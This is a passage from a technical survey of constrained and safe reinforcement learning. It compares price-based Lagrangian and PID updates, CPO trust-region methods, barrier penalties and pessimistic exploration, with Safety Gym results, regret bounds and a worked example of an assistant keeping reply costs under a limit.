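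They tested this in Safety Gym, where the ordinary update had produced oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most environments. They summed the excess cost over all training updates, without letting updates below the limit cancel those above it. In four environments, adding the proportional term reduced this sum for every integral gain below 0.1 and kept rewards high over a wide range of gains. In another example, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit. The four-environment results average only four runs per setting, but they are among the few that directly concern behaviour during learning.

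Stooke and colleagues also make two smaller changes to deal with scale. They divide the whole priced objective by 1 + λ, so that a high price doesn't cause huge policy updates. They also rescale the cost part of each update to the same size as the reward part, so that a price of 1 means roughly the same thing in every task. With this rescaling, multiplying or dividing all rewards by 10 hardly changed the learning curves, whereas without it the curves differed greatly. For an operator who can't guess a sensible starting price, the rescaling may be as useful as the extra control terms.

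Later evidence for PID control is weaker. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method that adds the remaining budget to the state, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary price updates, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of cases exceeded a cost of 83 with PID and 64 without.

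*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that continually estimates the disturbances pushing cost away from its target and compensates for them. Both the ordinary and the PID update can be written as special cases of it. The paper tests the method only in simulation and leaves real robots to future work.

### Getting one policy that keeps the limit

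Even when the price keeps swinging, the average of the policies can be right. In the running example, the operator can save the policy from every round and draw one at random for each new customer. After 12 rounds, this gives long replies to five customers in twelve at an average cost of 2.25 cents, which falls to 2.0025 cents after 1,200 rounds. In longer episodes, the system has to draw one policy at the start and use it until the end. Keeping hundreds of old copies is also awkward when the policies are large neural networks. Averaging doesn't help the customers served during learning, because each got a reply from the policy in use at the time.

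Regularisation makes the last policy itself converge. It adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a pull towards zero to the price. The bonus is τ times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. In the running example, the best policy at price λ then satisfies

p / (1 − p) = exp((0.20 − 3λ) / τ)

With τ = 0.05, a price of 0.0667 makes half the replies long, and a price of 0.0782 makes exactly one third long. The tie is gone, and a steady price now corresponds to a single mixture.

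The price update becomes

λ ← (1 − ητ) × λ + η × (C − d)

with clipping at zero and at a cap. The factor 1 − ητ damps the swings, but at a steady price it leaves the cost τλ above the limit, about 0.004 cents here. The entropy bonus has a side effect too. If there were no limit at all, the assistant should always send long replies, but with τ = 0.05 it would still send short ones 1.8% of the time. A smaller τ reduces both errors and also weakens the damping.

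In 2024, Müller and colleagues answered the question Efroni and colleagues had left open. They proved that a price-based method with regularisation can keep both regret and positive violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give this bound as T^0.93 for T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the bound on average excess per episode therefore takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √T bound. Other recent methods have √T bounds on positive violation, but according to Zuo and colleagues, they guarantee convergence only for the average policy.

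Their own method combines regularisation that fades over time with a safety margin that also shrinks. Its positive violation stays nearly constant however long the system learns, and its last policy converges. Its regret bound is T^(5/6), so halving the bound on average loss per episode takes 64 times as many episodes. Under these bounds, keeping total breaches nearly constant means learning much more slowly than letting them grow like √T. These are worst-case guarantees for problems small enough to list every state, and actual performance may be much better.

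### Caps on the price and penalties that start early

A cap keeps the price from rising too far after a stretch of violations or under a limit that no policy can meet. The cap has to be at least as high as the right price. If it were 0.05 in the running example, long replies would always score better, so the assistant would keep spending 4 cents on every question. Signed violation would also no longer equal price divided by step, because the price would stop rising with further violations once it reached the cap.

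Zuo and colleagues set the cap at 4H/Ξ, where H is the number of steps in an episode, Ξ is the slack, and the reward is at most 1 per step. In the running example, this is 4 quality points per cent, sixty times the right price, so the cap is safe but hardly restrictive. The method doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but someone has to supply a value for the slack.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows why skipping the small steps and computing the best price for the current policy outright fails. For a fixed policy, the price that minimises λ × (d − C) is zero whenever cost is below the limit and jumps to the cap as soon as cost is above it. Adding a quadratic term, λ²/(2β), removes the jump by making the best price β times the excess cost, up to the cap. But the price is then positive only while the policy is over the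 limit. To hold a price of 0.0667, the assistant has to stay 0.0667/β cents above the limit.

Yu and colleagues therefore add a second cost average that gives more weight to episodes with a high priced score. The price can then rise while the ordinary average is still within the limit. For small problems, they bound the remaining excess in terms of β, the slack and the cap. They also prove convergence to the best permitted policy, but only if β is calculated from the right price, which the learner has yet to find. On simulated tasks with camera images, their method earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping average cost within the limit.

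A barrier needs no separate price. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that an ordinary multiplier responds late and imposes no penalty while cost is within the limit. The objection about the missing penalty is too strong, since in the running example the price stays at 0.06 or above even in the low-cost rounds after the second. It does fit the price's first climb from zero, when most of the overshoot happens.

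Their penalty grows with the negative logarithm of the distance to the limit, which amounts to a price of

1 / (b × distance to the limit)

where *b* is a sharpness setting. Very close to the limit and beyond it, the price stays fixed at *b*, which avoids an infinite penalty. With b = 100, the running example comes to rest where this price equals 0.0667, at a distance of 0.15 cents. The average cost is then 1.85 cents and the quality 0.657, a loss of 0.01. With b = 20 the assistant spends only 1.25 cents and loses 0.05. The barrier thus gives up a known amount of reward to stay off the limit, but it relies on cost estimates, and a poor estimate can still carry the policy across.

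### Adjustable price or fixed penalty?

A fixed price can't oscillate, which is an advantage if the right value is already known. To study how hard that value is to find, Spoor and colleagues trained 2,480 policies on eight simulated tasks, using 25 fixed prices from 0.1 to 10, ordinary price updates and PID updates, with ten runs per setting. The best fixed price depended on both the task and the limit, and results varied widely between runs at the same price. On a circle-driving task with a limit of 25, the price they selected as best gave an average cost of only 4.75.

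In an earlier version of the study, which covered four of the tasks with a single limit, ordinary updates to the adjustable price matched the best fixed price on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attributed this to a very different course of learning. A plausible explanation is that the price starts near zero, so the robot learns its task before cost begins to matter. That is a drawback for a system whose early mistakes count. In the larger version, no method was consistently best, and the best method sometimes changed when only the limit changed. PID control was tested with a single setting and without its derivative term, so the results don't show much about what careful tuning could achieve.

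Finding a good fixed price also means running the system at bad ones. In a simulator this uses computing time, but an assistant in service exceeds its cost limit during each trial in which the price is too low.

A fixed price can also stop working when costs change. Suppose an operator in the running example sets the price at 0.07, so the assistant gives only short replies and stays within the limit. Then the supplier cuts the cost of a long reply from 4 cents to 2.5. Long replies now score 0.80 − 0.175 = 0.625 against 0.53 for short ones, so the assistant gives only long replies and spends 2.5 cents per question, which is over the 2-cent limit. An adjustable price would rise towards the new balance point of 0.133 and bring average spending back to 2 cents after some overspending.

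Spoor and colleagues point out that price-based methods were meant to approach a limit over time, not to enforce it strictly. They ask whether practitioners should train with a tighter limit than they need, and whether picking the best policy found during training makes more sense than worrying about breaches along the way. Picking the best policy afterwards suits training in a simulator, but not training on real customers.

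## Restricting each update to the policy

Price-based methods often correct excess cost late, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) note in *CSPO*. An alternative is to predict a new policy's cost before using it, and reject any change that would take the predicted cost over the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) developed this idea into a method for neural network policies in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Much of the later work on restricted updates starts from this method, usually called CPO.

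### Predicting the cost of a policy from old data

CPO works with discounted totals, so a cost at step *t* counts γᵗ times its amount, where γ is the discount factor. The learner first runs its current policy π for a batch of episodes. From these it estimates a cost advantage A(s, a) for each state and action. This is the extra future cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and then going back to π, compared with following π throughout. The predicted cost of a new policy π′ is

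predicted C(π′) = C(π) + E[ A(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

with the states drawn from the old policy's data and the actions from the new policy. The learner doesn't have to run π′ for this, because it can reweight the actions it has already recorded. Suppose the assistant in the running example has sent 20 long replies and 80 short ones, and the learner is considering a policy with 30% long replies. It counts each long reply 1.5 times and each short one 0.875 times, which gives a predicted average cost of 1.9 cents. This is correct, since 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9.

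The prediction is exact here because there is only one state. With several states, a new policy also changes how often each state occurs, and the old data don't reflect this change. In the version of the example where half of all short first replies lead to a follow-up question, suppose the assistant gives long replies to 20% of first questions and 20% of follow-ups. A conversation then costs 2.24 cents on average. If a proposed update changes these rates to 10% for first questions and 30% for follow-ups, the formula without discounting gives 2.14 cents. The true figure is 2.155, because follow-ups would occur in 45% of conversations and the formula uses the old 40%.

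The error comes from changing both shares at once and is proportional to the product of the two changes. Halving both changes would cut the error to a quarter, which is why CPO allows only small steps.

### Choosing the step

CPO measures the size of a step by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In state *s* it is

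KL(π′ ‖ π) = the sum over actions *a* of π′(a|s) × ln( π′(a|s) / π(a|s) )

where π(a|s) is the probability that π takes action *a* in state *s*. The divergence is zero if the two policies choose in the same way and grows as they move apart. CPO averages it over the states in the old data and requires the average to be at most δ. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region. With δ = 0.01, an assistant that gives long replies 20% of the time can raise that share to about 25.8% in one update.

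Each round of CPO has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its cost and the advantages for reward and cost.
2. Among the policies in the trust region with a predicted cost within the limit, pick the one with the highest predicted reward.
3. If there is no such policy, take a recovery step: ignore reward and reduce the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows.
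4. Check the chosen step against the estimates from the batch, and shorten it until it passes.

For a network with thousands of weights, even the second step is too hard to solve exactly. Achiam and colleagues treat reward and cost as linear in the change to the weights, and the KL divergence as quadratic. The problem then has only one unknown for each limit and one for the trust region. The final check is needed because a step computed from these approximations can break the conditions.

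In the running example, suppose all estimates are exact and the assistant starts with 20% long replies. Successive updates raise the share to 25.8%, 32.2%, and then 33.3%, where the 2-cent limit stops it. The share stays there, whereas the ordinary price loop kept alternating between long and short replies. CPO also calculates a price on cost. Because it calculates a new price at each update instead of gradually raising the old one, the price can jump from zero in the first two updates to 0.0667 in the third.

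If the assistant instead starts with half its replies long, it spends an average of 2.5 cents per reply, and every policy in the trust region costs more than 2 cents. Two recovery steps reduce the share of long replies to 43% and then 36%, and a normal update reduces it to one third. By then, three batches of customers have received replies from policies that cost an average of 2.5, 2.29 and 2.08 cents per reply.

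Real estimates are also noisy. At the one-third mixture, the average cost of 100 replies has a standard error of 0.14 cents. A learner that relies on such a batch will often accept a policy that is slightly too expensive.

### What the guarantee is worth

For every normal update, Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the new policy's cost can exceed the limit:

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × A_max / (1 − γ)²

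A_max is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. Because the bound starts from the limit *d* and not from the previous policy's cost, the permitted excess doesn't build up from one update to the next.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A_max = 0.1, the permitted excess is

0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140

If each step costs at most 1, though, the discounted total can't exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The guarantee therefore adds no limit in this case, and the argument for CPO has to rest on its measured behaviour. With γ = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the permitted excess is 1.3 and the highest possible total is 10, so the bound can be useful for tasks in which costs appear quickly. The bound doesn't cover recovery steps or errors in estimating the advantages. Tangri and Calliess point out that their own bound also leaves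 out these estimation errors.

Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that stays within the limit every time, provided the first policy does. It adds a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence to the predicted cost before comparing the total with the limit. With the numbers above, the multiple is about 1,400, so a step that leaves the predicted cost one unit below the limit can have a KL divergence of at most 0.0000005, about 1/20,000 of the 0.01 that CPO allows. They dropped this version in practice because its steps might be too small, and an operator who insisted on the guarantee would get almost no learning.

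### From the first tests to Safety Gym

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. They compared it with a method that used the same trust region but adjusted a penalty weight on cost during training. CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there, while the penalty method often overshot or overcorrected. With the penalty method, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its cost then rose faster than the penalty weight could. Starting the weight at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could cut its reward substantially.

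Most of these curves show a tightened cost, which adds the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state in the near future. Achiam and colleagues checked the actual cost separately and found that CPO nearly met the limit without the tightening and came closer with it.

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, got a very different result with Safety Gym. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged robot), three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two hazard densities. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and the limit was an average total of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The point and the car trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged robot for 100 million, with three runs for each method and task.

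The unconstrained methods were PPO, a common learning algorithm that also keeps its updates small, and TRPO, which has the same trust region as CPO but no cost limit. Ray and colleagues ran each method with and without an adjustable penalty on cost. The results below are averages over all tasks, as a percentage of PPO's.

| Method | Reward of final policy | Excess cost of final policy | Cost per step over training |
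|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO | 109 | 113 | 100 |
| PPO with a price | 24 | 2.6 | 24.5 |
| TRPO with a price | 33 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| CPO | 78 | 59 | 65 |

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as TRPO with a cost penalty, but it did so by exceeding the cost limit, and it incurred about 2.4 times as much cost during training. On the four-legged robot's tasks, CPO finished slightly further over the limit than unconstrained PPO. The penalty-based methods kept that robot close to the limit but earned at most about 5% of PPO's reward. OpenAI's release note described the finding as overturning a previous result in the field.

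Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's poor results to its approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They left out the learned failure predictor used in 2017 to tighten the cost and tuned every method by hand, so the comparison doesn't show CPO at its best.

Price-based methods have approximation errors too, but such errors hurt CPO more, plausibly because CPO doesn't account for past excesses. Suppose every update in the running example ends up 0.3 cents more expensive than predicted. CPO targets 2 cents at each update and ends up at 2.3 each time. An adjustable price keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above 2 cents, so it eventually corrects the same error.

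Each policy also stays in use for a whole batch. For the point and the car, a batch was 30,000 steps, so a bad update affected 30 episodes before the learner could correct it. Ray and colleagues see a more basic limitation in standard methods that learn only from fresh experience and have no model of their surroundings: they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. This remains true even with a trust region or a penalty for unsafe events.

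### Aiming for less than full compliance in one step

CPO aims to bring the next policy fully within the limit whenever the trust region permits. Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, argue for smaller improvements in safety instead. Their method first solves a simplified problem, independent of any particular network, whose solution is guaranteed to be closer to the set of safe policies. It then trains the network to imitate that solution. They report more stable learning, particularly early on, before the policy has learned where the limit lies. Even the simplest version matched or beat highly tuned competing methods on difficult tasks. They also prove that the method converges to the safe set, though this doesn't rule out breaches along the way.

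*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) takes a similar approach to tasks where the permitted cost is zero. Each update mixes the best step for reward with the best step for cost, and the mixture has to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction. The rest of the update can go toward improving reward. Earlier methods often either kept breaking the limit or became too cautious to do the task, and this method is meant to avoid both problems.

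### Adding a margin for rare expensive episodes

Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization puts Tangri and Calliess's limit on the probability of a high-cost episode inside CPO's trust region. The limit uses the variance of the total cost, which the learner has to predict for a policy it hasn't run. CPO's prediction formula works only for quantities that add up step by step, so Tangri and Calliess write the squared total as a sum of contributions from each step. Without discounting, a step that costs *c* after earlier costs totaling *y* contributes c² + 2yc. If a conversation has a 1-cent reply followed by a 4-cent one, the contributions are 1 and 16 + 8 = 24, which add up to 25, the square of the 5-cent total. The state has to include the running total *y*.

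The recovery rule has two stages. If the trust region contains no policy with an average cost within the limit, the learner reduces the average cost. If the region contains a policy that meets this limit but none that meets the stricter Cantelli condition, the learner gets as close to that condition as it can.

Tangri and Calliess also tested the method on a navigation task and a small grid of icy tiles, in addition to the battery-powered walking robot. They ran it and three other constrained methods 30 times on each task. The table shows the number of runs in which the average breach rate over the second half of training was within the permitted 2%.

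| Method | Walking | Navigation | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantelli condition with trust region | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| Counted breaches with trust region (CPO) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CVaR with trust region | 0 | 26 | 16 |
| CVaR with a price | 1 | 14 | 0 |

On the navigation task, the CVaR method with a trust region was as reliable as the Cantelli method and earned an average reward of 6.4, compared with 4.0 for the Cantelli method and 69 for the unconstrained learner. On the icy grid, the Cantelli method earned 0.67, the two trust-region methods it was compared with earned 0.93 and 0.96, and the unconstrained learner earned 1. A very cautious condition is therefore not always worth the lost reward.

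In all 60 runs on the walking and navigation tasks, the policy converged but still violated the Cantelli condition. Yet 56 of them met the 2% limit, because the inequality is so conservative that a policy could narrowly miss the condition and still meet the limit. The formal bound on violations during training can't explain this result because it is infinite here. Its denominator contains (1 − γ)², as CPO's does, and Tangri and Calliess didn't discount costs (γ = 1).

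### Penalising cost before it reaches the limit

Yang and colleagues' pre-emptive penalty, which grows as cost approaches the limit, also works inside a trust region. Their method predicts a new policy's cost with CPO's formula, then subtracts the penalty from the predicted reward. CPO instead rejects policies that are over the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a progressively increasing penalty to counter the instability of learners close to the limit.

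A penalty inside the limit shifts the best policy away from the true optimum. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) raises this objection against barrier methods in general. Yang and colleagues bound the resulting loss in quality by the number of limits divided by the sharpness of the barrier, plus a term for an exploration bonus. With one limit, a sharpness of 100 and no bonus, the bound is 0.01, which is exactly the loss in the running example.

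The exploration bonus is harder to defend. It applies near the limit and goes to actions with a large effect on cost. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, an action that raises cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. Yet Yang and colleagues say the bonus encourages the system to stay within the limit.

The experiments tested the method on four simulated robots that had to move fast under a speed limit. The cost limit was half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO policy, and each method was run six times. The table compares the method with TRPO plus an adjustable penalty on cost.

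| Robot | Cost limit | Price: reward | Price: cost | Pre-emptive: reward | Pre-emptive: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 | 259 | 1,342 | 239 |
| Walker | 333 | 2,785 | 295 | 3,572 | 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 | 467 | 3,752 | 449 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,303 | 515 | 3,747 | 432 |

The pre-emptive method's average cost was within the limit on all four robots, and its results varied much less between runs than the price-based method's. For HalfCheetah, the 95% confidence interval around the average cost was ±16 for the pre-emptive method and ±294 for the price-based method. With intervals that wide, the averages alone don't show that the price-based method breaks the limit.

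One competing method with an adaptive penalty also kept its average cost within all four limits, but earned 17% to 28% less reward. Another, which also uses a logarithmic barrier, exceeded three of the limits, so a barrier alone is evidently not enough to keep the average cost within them.

These averages don't show how often a policy exceeded the limit during learning. Yang and colleagues report that cost stayed below the limit throughout on two further tasks, in which a point and a car drive in circles. They also claim to prove that their method's cumulative violation is lower than that of price-based methods, by a gap that grows without bound. If violation counts only cost above the limit, this can't be true of every price-based method, because the total can't go below zero and so can't be ever further below a total that stays bounded.

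### Where to start, and when to restrict updates

A restricted update makes most sense when the operator already has a policy within the limit, costs appear soon after the actions that cause them, and each batch is large enough to measure the average cost accurately. The policy can then improve in small steps, and the learner doesn't have to exceed the limit to find the right penalty weight. If the predicted costs are persistently wrong, an adjustable penalty weight is safer because it responds to the measured excess over the limit. The two methods can also be combined, and TRPO with an adjustable penalty weight had the smallest final excess in Safety Gym.

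CPO and Lagrangian methods can both start from a policy that is over the limit, but the excess affects customers until the learner corrects it. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies poor starting policies and approximation errors as sources of policies that break the limit, and combines a penalty with a trust region to deal with both.

A safe starting policy can support a stronger guarantee if the operator knows more about the system. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) combines safety measurements from test runs with a bound on how quickly safety can change as the network's weights change. Together these identify a region of weights around the current policy that is known to be safe, and the method moves each proposed update into that region. If the first policy is safe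 and this step succeeds every time, all later policies are safe too. The experiments were small, covering a regression problem with harmful training data and a simple control task in which the system learned from a malicious expert.

A starting policy also has to try more than one action. "Always short" is safely within the 2-cent limit, but it gives long replies zero probability. The KL divergence from it to any policy that sends long replies is infinite, so no trust region around it contains such a policy. A price loop also gets stuck if it learns only from its own replies, because it never collects data on long ones. The operator has to add a few long replies by hand. If one reply in 1,000 is long at the start, a trust region with δ = 0.01 allows about eight in 1,000 after the first update.

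## Exploring while keeping within the limit

An operator who starts with "always short" has to decide how many long replies to add. If a long reply costs 4 cents, making one reply in three long keeps the average at the 2-cent limit. If it costs 20 cents, the same share brings the average to 7.3 cents. The assistant can learn the cost only by sending long replies, so the number it can safely send depends on how expensive they could still turn out to be.

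### Confidence intervals from visit counts

Suppose the operator caps spending at 20 cents per reply, so every cost lies between 0 and 20 cents. After *n* long replies, a classical result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average cost within

20 × √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

cents of the observed average. δ is the probability that this fails at least once, and N is the largest number of long replies for which it has to hold. N appears because the learner looks at the interval after every reply, and each look is another chance to be wrong. With N = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the distance is about 54/√n cents, which is 5.4 cents after 100 long replies and 1 cent after 2,900.

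With many states, the learner keeps a separate count for each combination of state, action and step. It also needs intervals for the transition probabilities, because an action's full cost includes whatever it leads to later. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use the same basic width for rewards, costs and transitions:

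β = √( ln(16 S² A H T / δ) / n )

for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes. A combination that the system rarely visits keeps a wide interval however long the system runs.

The learner then has to decide which end of each interval to plan with, a choice that is harder for cost than for reward. For reward, learners usually plan with the upper end, which researchers call optimism. A learner that went by plain averages might stop sending long replies if the first few happened to be poor, and never find out that they are better. The upper end stays high for anything the learner has seldom tried, which gives it a reason to try again.

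### Optimism about both reward and cost

Efroni and colleagues' OptCMDP is optimistic about both reward and cost, so it plans with the lower end of the cost interval. Before each episode, it considers every CMDP that fits the data so far and follows the policy with the highest reward achievable within the limit in any of them. The true CMDP is very probably among them, in which case the search has a solution if the real limit is achievable. A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, builds the uncertainty into the reward and cost estimates, which makes the linear programme smaller by a factor of about S.

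In the running example, suppose the learner already knows that a short reply costs 1 cent, and the observed average for long replies stays at 4 cents. OptCMDP plans as if a long reply cost 4 − 54/√n cents. Until that figure rises above 2 cents, sending only long replies looks affordable, so the assistant sends about 725 in a row and overspends by about 1,450 cents. After that it mixes short and long replies, but always sends too many long ones. After 14,300 questions it has sent about 7,400 long replies and is about 7,800 cents over the limit.

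These mistakes shrink over time, because running a policy whose cost was underestimated produces data that narrow the interval. The interval shrinks like 1/√n, and adding up 1/√n over T episodes gives about 2√T, so regret and positive violation both grow like √T. Leaving out constants, each totals 1,000 over a million episodes, or an average of 0.001 per episode. An operator with a reserve of money may be happy with this, but if the cost is harm, most of it comes early, when the learner has the least data.

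### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

For a limit that has to hold from the first question, the learner can plan with the upper end of the cost interval. It also needs a baseline policy, here "always short" at 1 cent. If it sends long replies to a share *p* of questions and U is the upper bound on their average cost, the overall average is at most (1 − p) × 1 + p × U. Keeping this within 2 cents gives the mixing rule:

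p ≤ (limit − baseline cost) / (U − baseline cost)

| Long replies so far | Upper bound U (cents) | Permitted share of long replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 9.4 | 11.9% |
| 2,900 | 5 | 25% |
| Cost known exactly | 4 | 33.3% |

The permitted share is never zero, so the learner keeps collecting data on long replies. This data lowers U, which raises the share. Without a cap on the cost of a reply, U would start infinite and the learner could never begin collecting this data.

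If the observed average again stays at 4 cents, U falls to 5 cents after about 14,300 questions. By then the assistant has lost about 375 points of quality compared with the best mixture, whereas "always short" would have lost about 950. It has also left about 5,600 cents of its allowance unspent. The optimistic learner had overspent by 7,800 cents after the same number of questions.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, apply the mixing rule to whole policies. Their method, S-OPS, uses optimistic cost estimates to find a promising policy, then calculates a pessimistic cost for it. At the start of each episode, S-OPS randomly picks either this policy or the baseline, with probabilities that the rule permits, and follows its pick until the episode ends. If there are several limits, the strictest one determines the probabilities.

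With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, even if the trial policy's own expected cost is far above it. This is fine when the limit is on a shared expense, but harder to defend when it is on harm, because the customers who happen to get the trial policy bear its full risk. The average looks acceptable only because everyone else got the baseline.

OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, builds the caution into the choice of policy and needs no such draw. Before each episode it does the following:

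1. Estimate rewards, costs and transitions from all earlier episodes.
2. Calculate a pessimistic cost for the baseline. If this is at least halfway from the baseline's known cost to the limit, run the baseline.
3. Otherwise, consider all policies with a pessimistic cost within the limit, and run the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The second step applies to the early episodes, when even the baseline looks unsafe. Policies close to the baseline are the first to pass the test in the third step, and the learner gradually moves on to policies further from it. With one state and a known baseline cost, the third step gives the same shares as the mixing rule.

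Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy that OptPess-LP uses exceeds the limit, while regret grows like √T divided by the slack. But the constants are large. In a small problem with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps, a million episodes and δ = 1%, the method adds 101 times β to each estimated cost for pessimism. If costs lie between 0 and 1, this addition exceeds the highest possible cost until the learner has tried a given combination of state, action and step about 310,000 times, and there are 500 combinations. Applied as written, the formula would keep the learner on the baseline for the whole million episodes.

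Conservative bandits limit the reward lost relative to a baseline, instead of limiting cost. A bandit problem has a single state and one decision per episode, like the running example. Suppose the assistant may lose at most 5% of the quality of "always short", and a new form of reply could have a quality of 0. A trial then risks 0.60 points, and each question adds 0.03 points of credit, so the assistant can make one trial in every 20 questions. This 5% rate is close to the 5.3% above, but here unused credit accumulates, so after 1,000 short replies the assistant could make about 50 trials in a row, which the mixing rule wouldn't allow.

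Efroni and colleagues describe CPO as a practical version of conservative exploration in which the latest policy becomes the new baseline. They also discuss a 2020 method by Zheng and Ratliff that extends conservative exploration to cost limits. With high probability, the method stays within the limits throughout, but the learner has to know the transition probabilities in advance. Its regret grows like T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 when T is a million episodes.

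### Why the learner has to know something safe

Suppose the assistant has two forms of reply, A and B. One costs 1 cent and the other 4 cents, but nobody knows which is which. If the assistant uses A for a share *q* of questions, the average cost is 1 + 3q cents if A is the expensive form and 4 − 3q cents if B is. The two averages add up to 5 cents, so at least one of them is 2.5 cents or more. Any starting policy therefore breaks the 2-cent limit in at least one of the two cases.

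Bernasconi and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2022. Even in simple bandit problems, a learner without a known baseline cannot both stay within the limit throughout with high probability and keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes. Stradi and colleagues cite this result as their reason for assuming a known baseline, and they consider the assumption mild because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no limit. That is plausible for an advertising system that can decline to bid, but less so for a medical assistant, where giving no answer can also do harm.

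The baseline's slack determines how fast the learner can explore. If the baseline cost 1.9 cents instead of 1, the slack would be 0.1 cents, and with U at 20 cents the assistant could send long replies to only 0.55% of customers.

A small slack also continues to reduce quality later on. Suppose the best form of reply costs exactly 2 cents. After T questions, the learner still can't distinguish this from a cost of about 2 + 1/√T cents, so it has to use the baseline often enough to stay within the limit in both cases. At T = 10,000, the possible excess is 0.01 cents, so the baseline has to answer about 1% of questions if the slack is 1 cent and about 9% if it is 0.1 cents. In general, the baseline's share is about 1 / (slack × √T). If each baseline reply loses a fixed amount of quality, the total loss over T questions is about √T / slack.

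In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) use an argument of this kind to prove a lower bound for every learner that stays within the limit throughout. Here ρ is the largest slack that any policy has. Stradi and colleagues had already proved the √T/ρ bound for every learner whose positive violation grows more slowly than √T. OptCMDP avoids the factor 1/ρ but lets its positive violation grow like √T.

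The learner may not know the policy with the largest slack. Zuo and Stradi write *d* for the slack of the baseline it does know, and prove that the loss is then at least of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

The second term comes from the search for a safer baseline. Suppose one of two actions would provide the large slack, but the learner doesn't know which. To be safe in both cases, it can use the two actions in only about a fraction d/ρ of episodes, and it learns little from each use when ρ is small. So it needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell them apart.

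The method, MA-OPS, reaches this bound up to logarithmic factors. It first explores to find a safer baseline, using the mixing rule to stay within the limit. It switches to concentrating on reward once the slack it can prove for some policy is at least half of an optimistic estimate of the largest possible slack. With costs between 0 and 1, d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the bound is 11,000, leaving out constants, compared with 100,000 for a learner that keeps using its original baseline. It makes sense to look for a safer baseline before looking for better replies.

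### Learning without a known baseline

If the operator doesn't know a safe policy but will accept some early breaches, the learner can tighten the limit by a safety margin that shrinks over time.

OptPess-PrimalDual, the second method by Liu and colleagues, tightens the cost limit by a margin when it updates the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight on cost. Its cost estimates are optimistic, so its caution comes entirely from the margin, which shrinks roughly like 1/√t by episode *t*. The margin makes the multiplier rise faster, and later episodes under the limit offset the early excess. As a result, the signed violation stays below a constant however long the system runs, while regret grows like √T / slack.

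The word "bounded" can be misleading, because the bound depends on how long the margin takes to fall to half the slack. In the small problem with 20 states and a slack of 1 per episode, that takes about 100 billion episodes.

Signed violation is not a useful measure when the cost is harm, because it lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. Positive violation doesn't allow this, so FlexDOME, the method by Zuo and colleagues that keeps positive violation nearly constant, needs a margin that covers the error in each episode separately. The slowest part of the error shrinks like t^(−1/6), so the margin has to shrink at that rate too. After a million episodes, it is still a tenth of its starting size, apart from a logarithmic factor. Adding up t^(−1/6) over T episodes gives about 1.2 × T^(5/6), which gives the regret bound.

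At a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000 and √T is 1,000, again ignoring constants. In the running example, suppose the margin starts at the full slack of 1 cent. Each cent of tightening lowers quality by 0.0667 points per question, so over a million questions the total loss is about 8,000 points if the margin shrinks like t^(−1/6) and about 133 if it shrinks like 1/√t.

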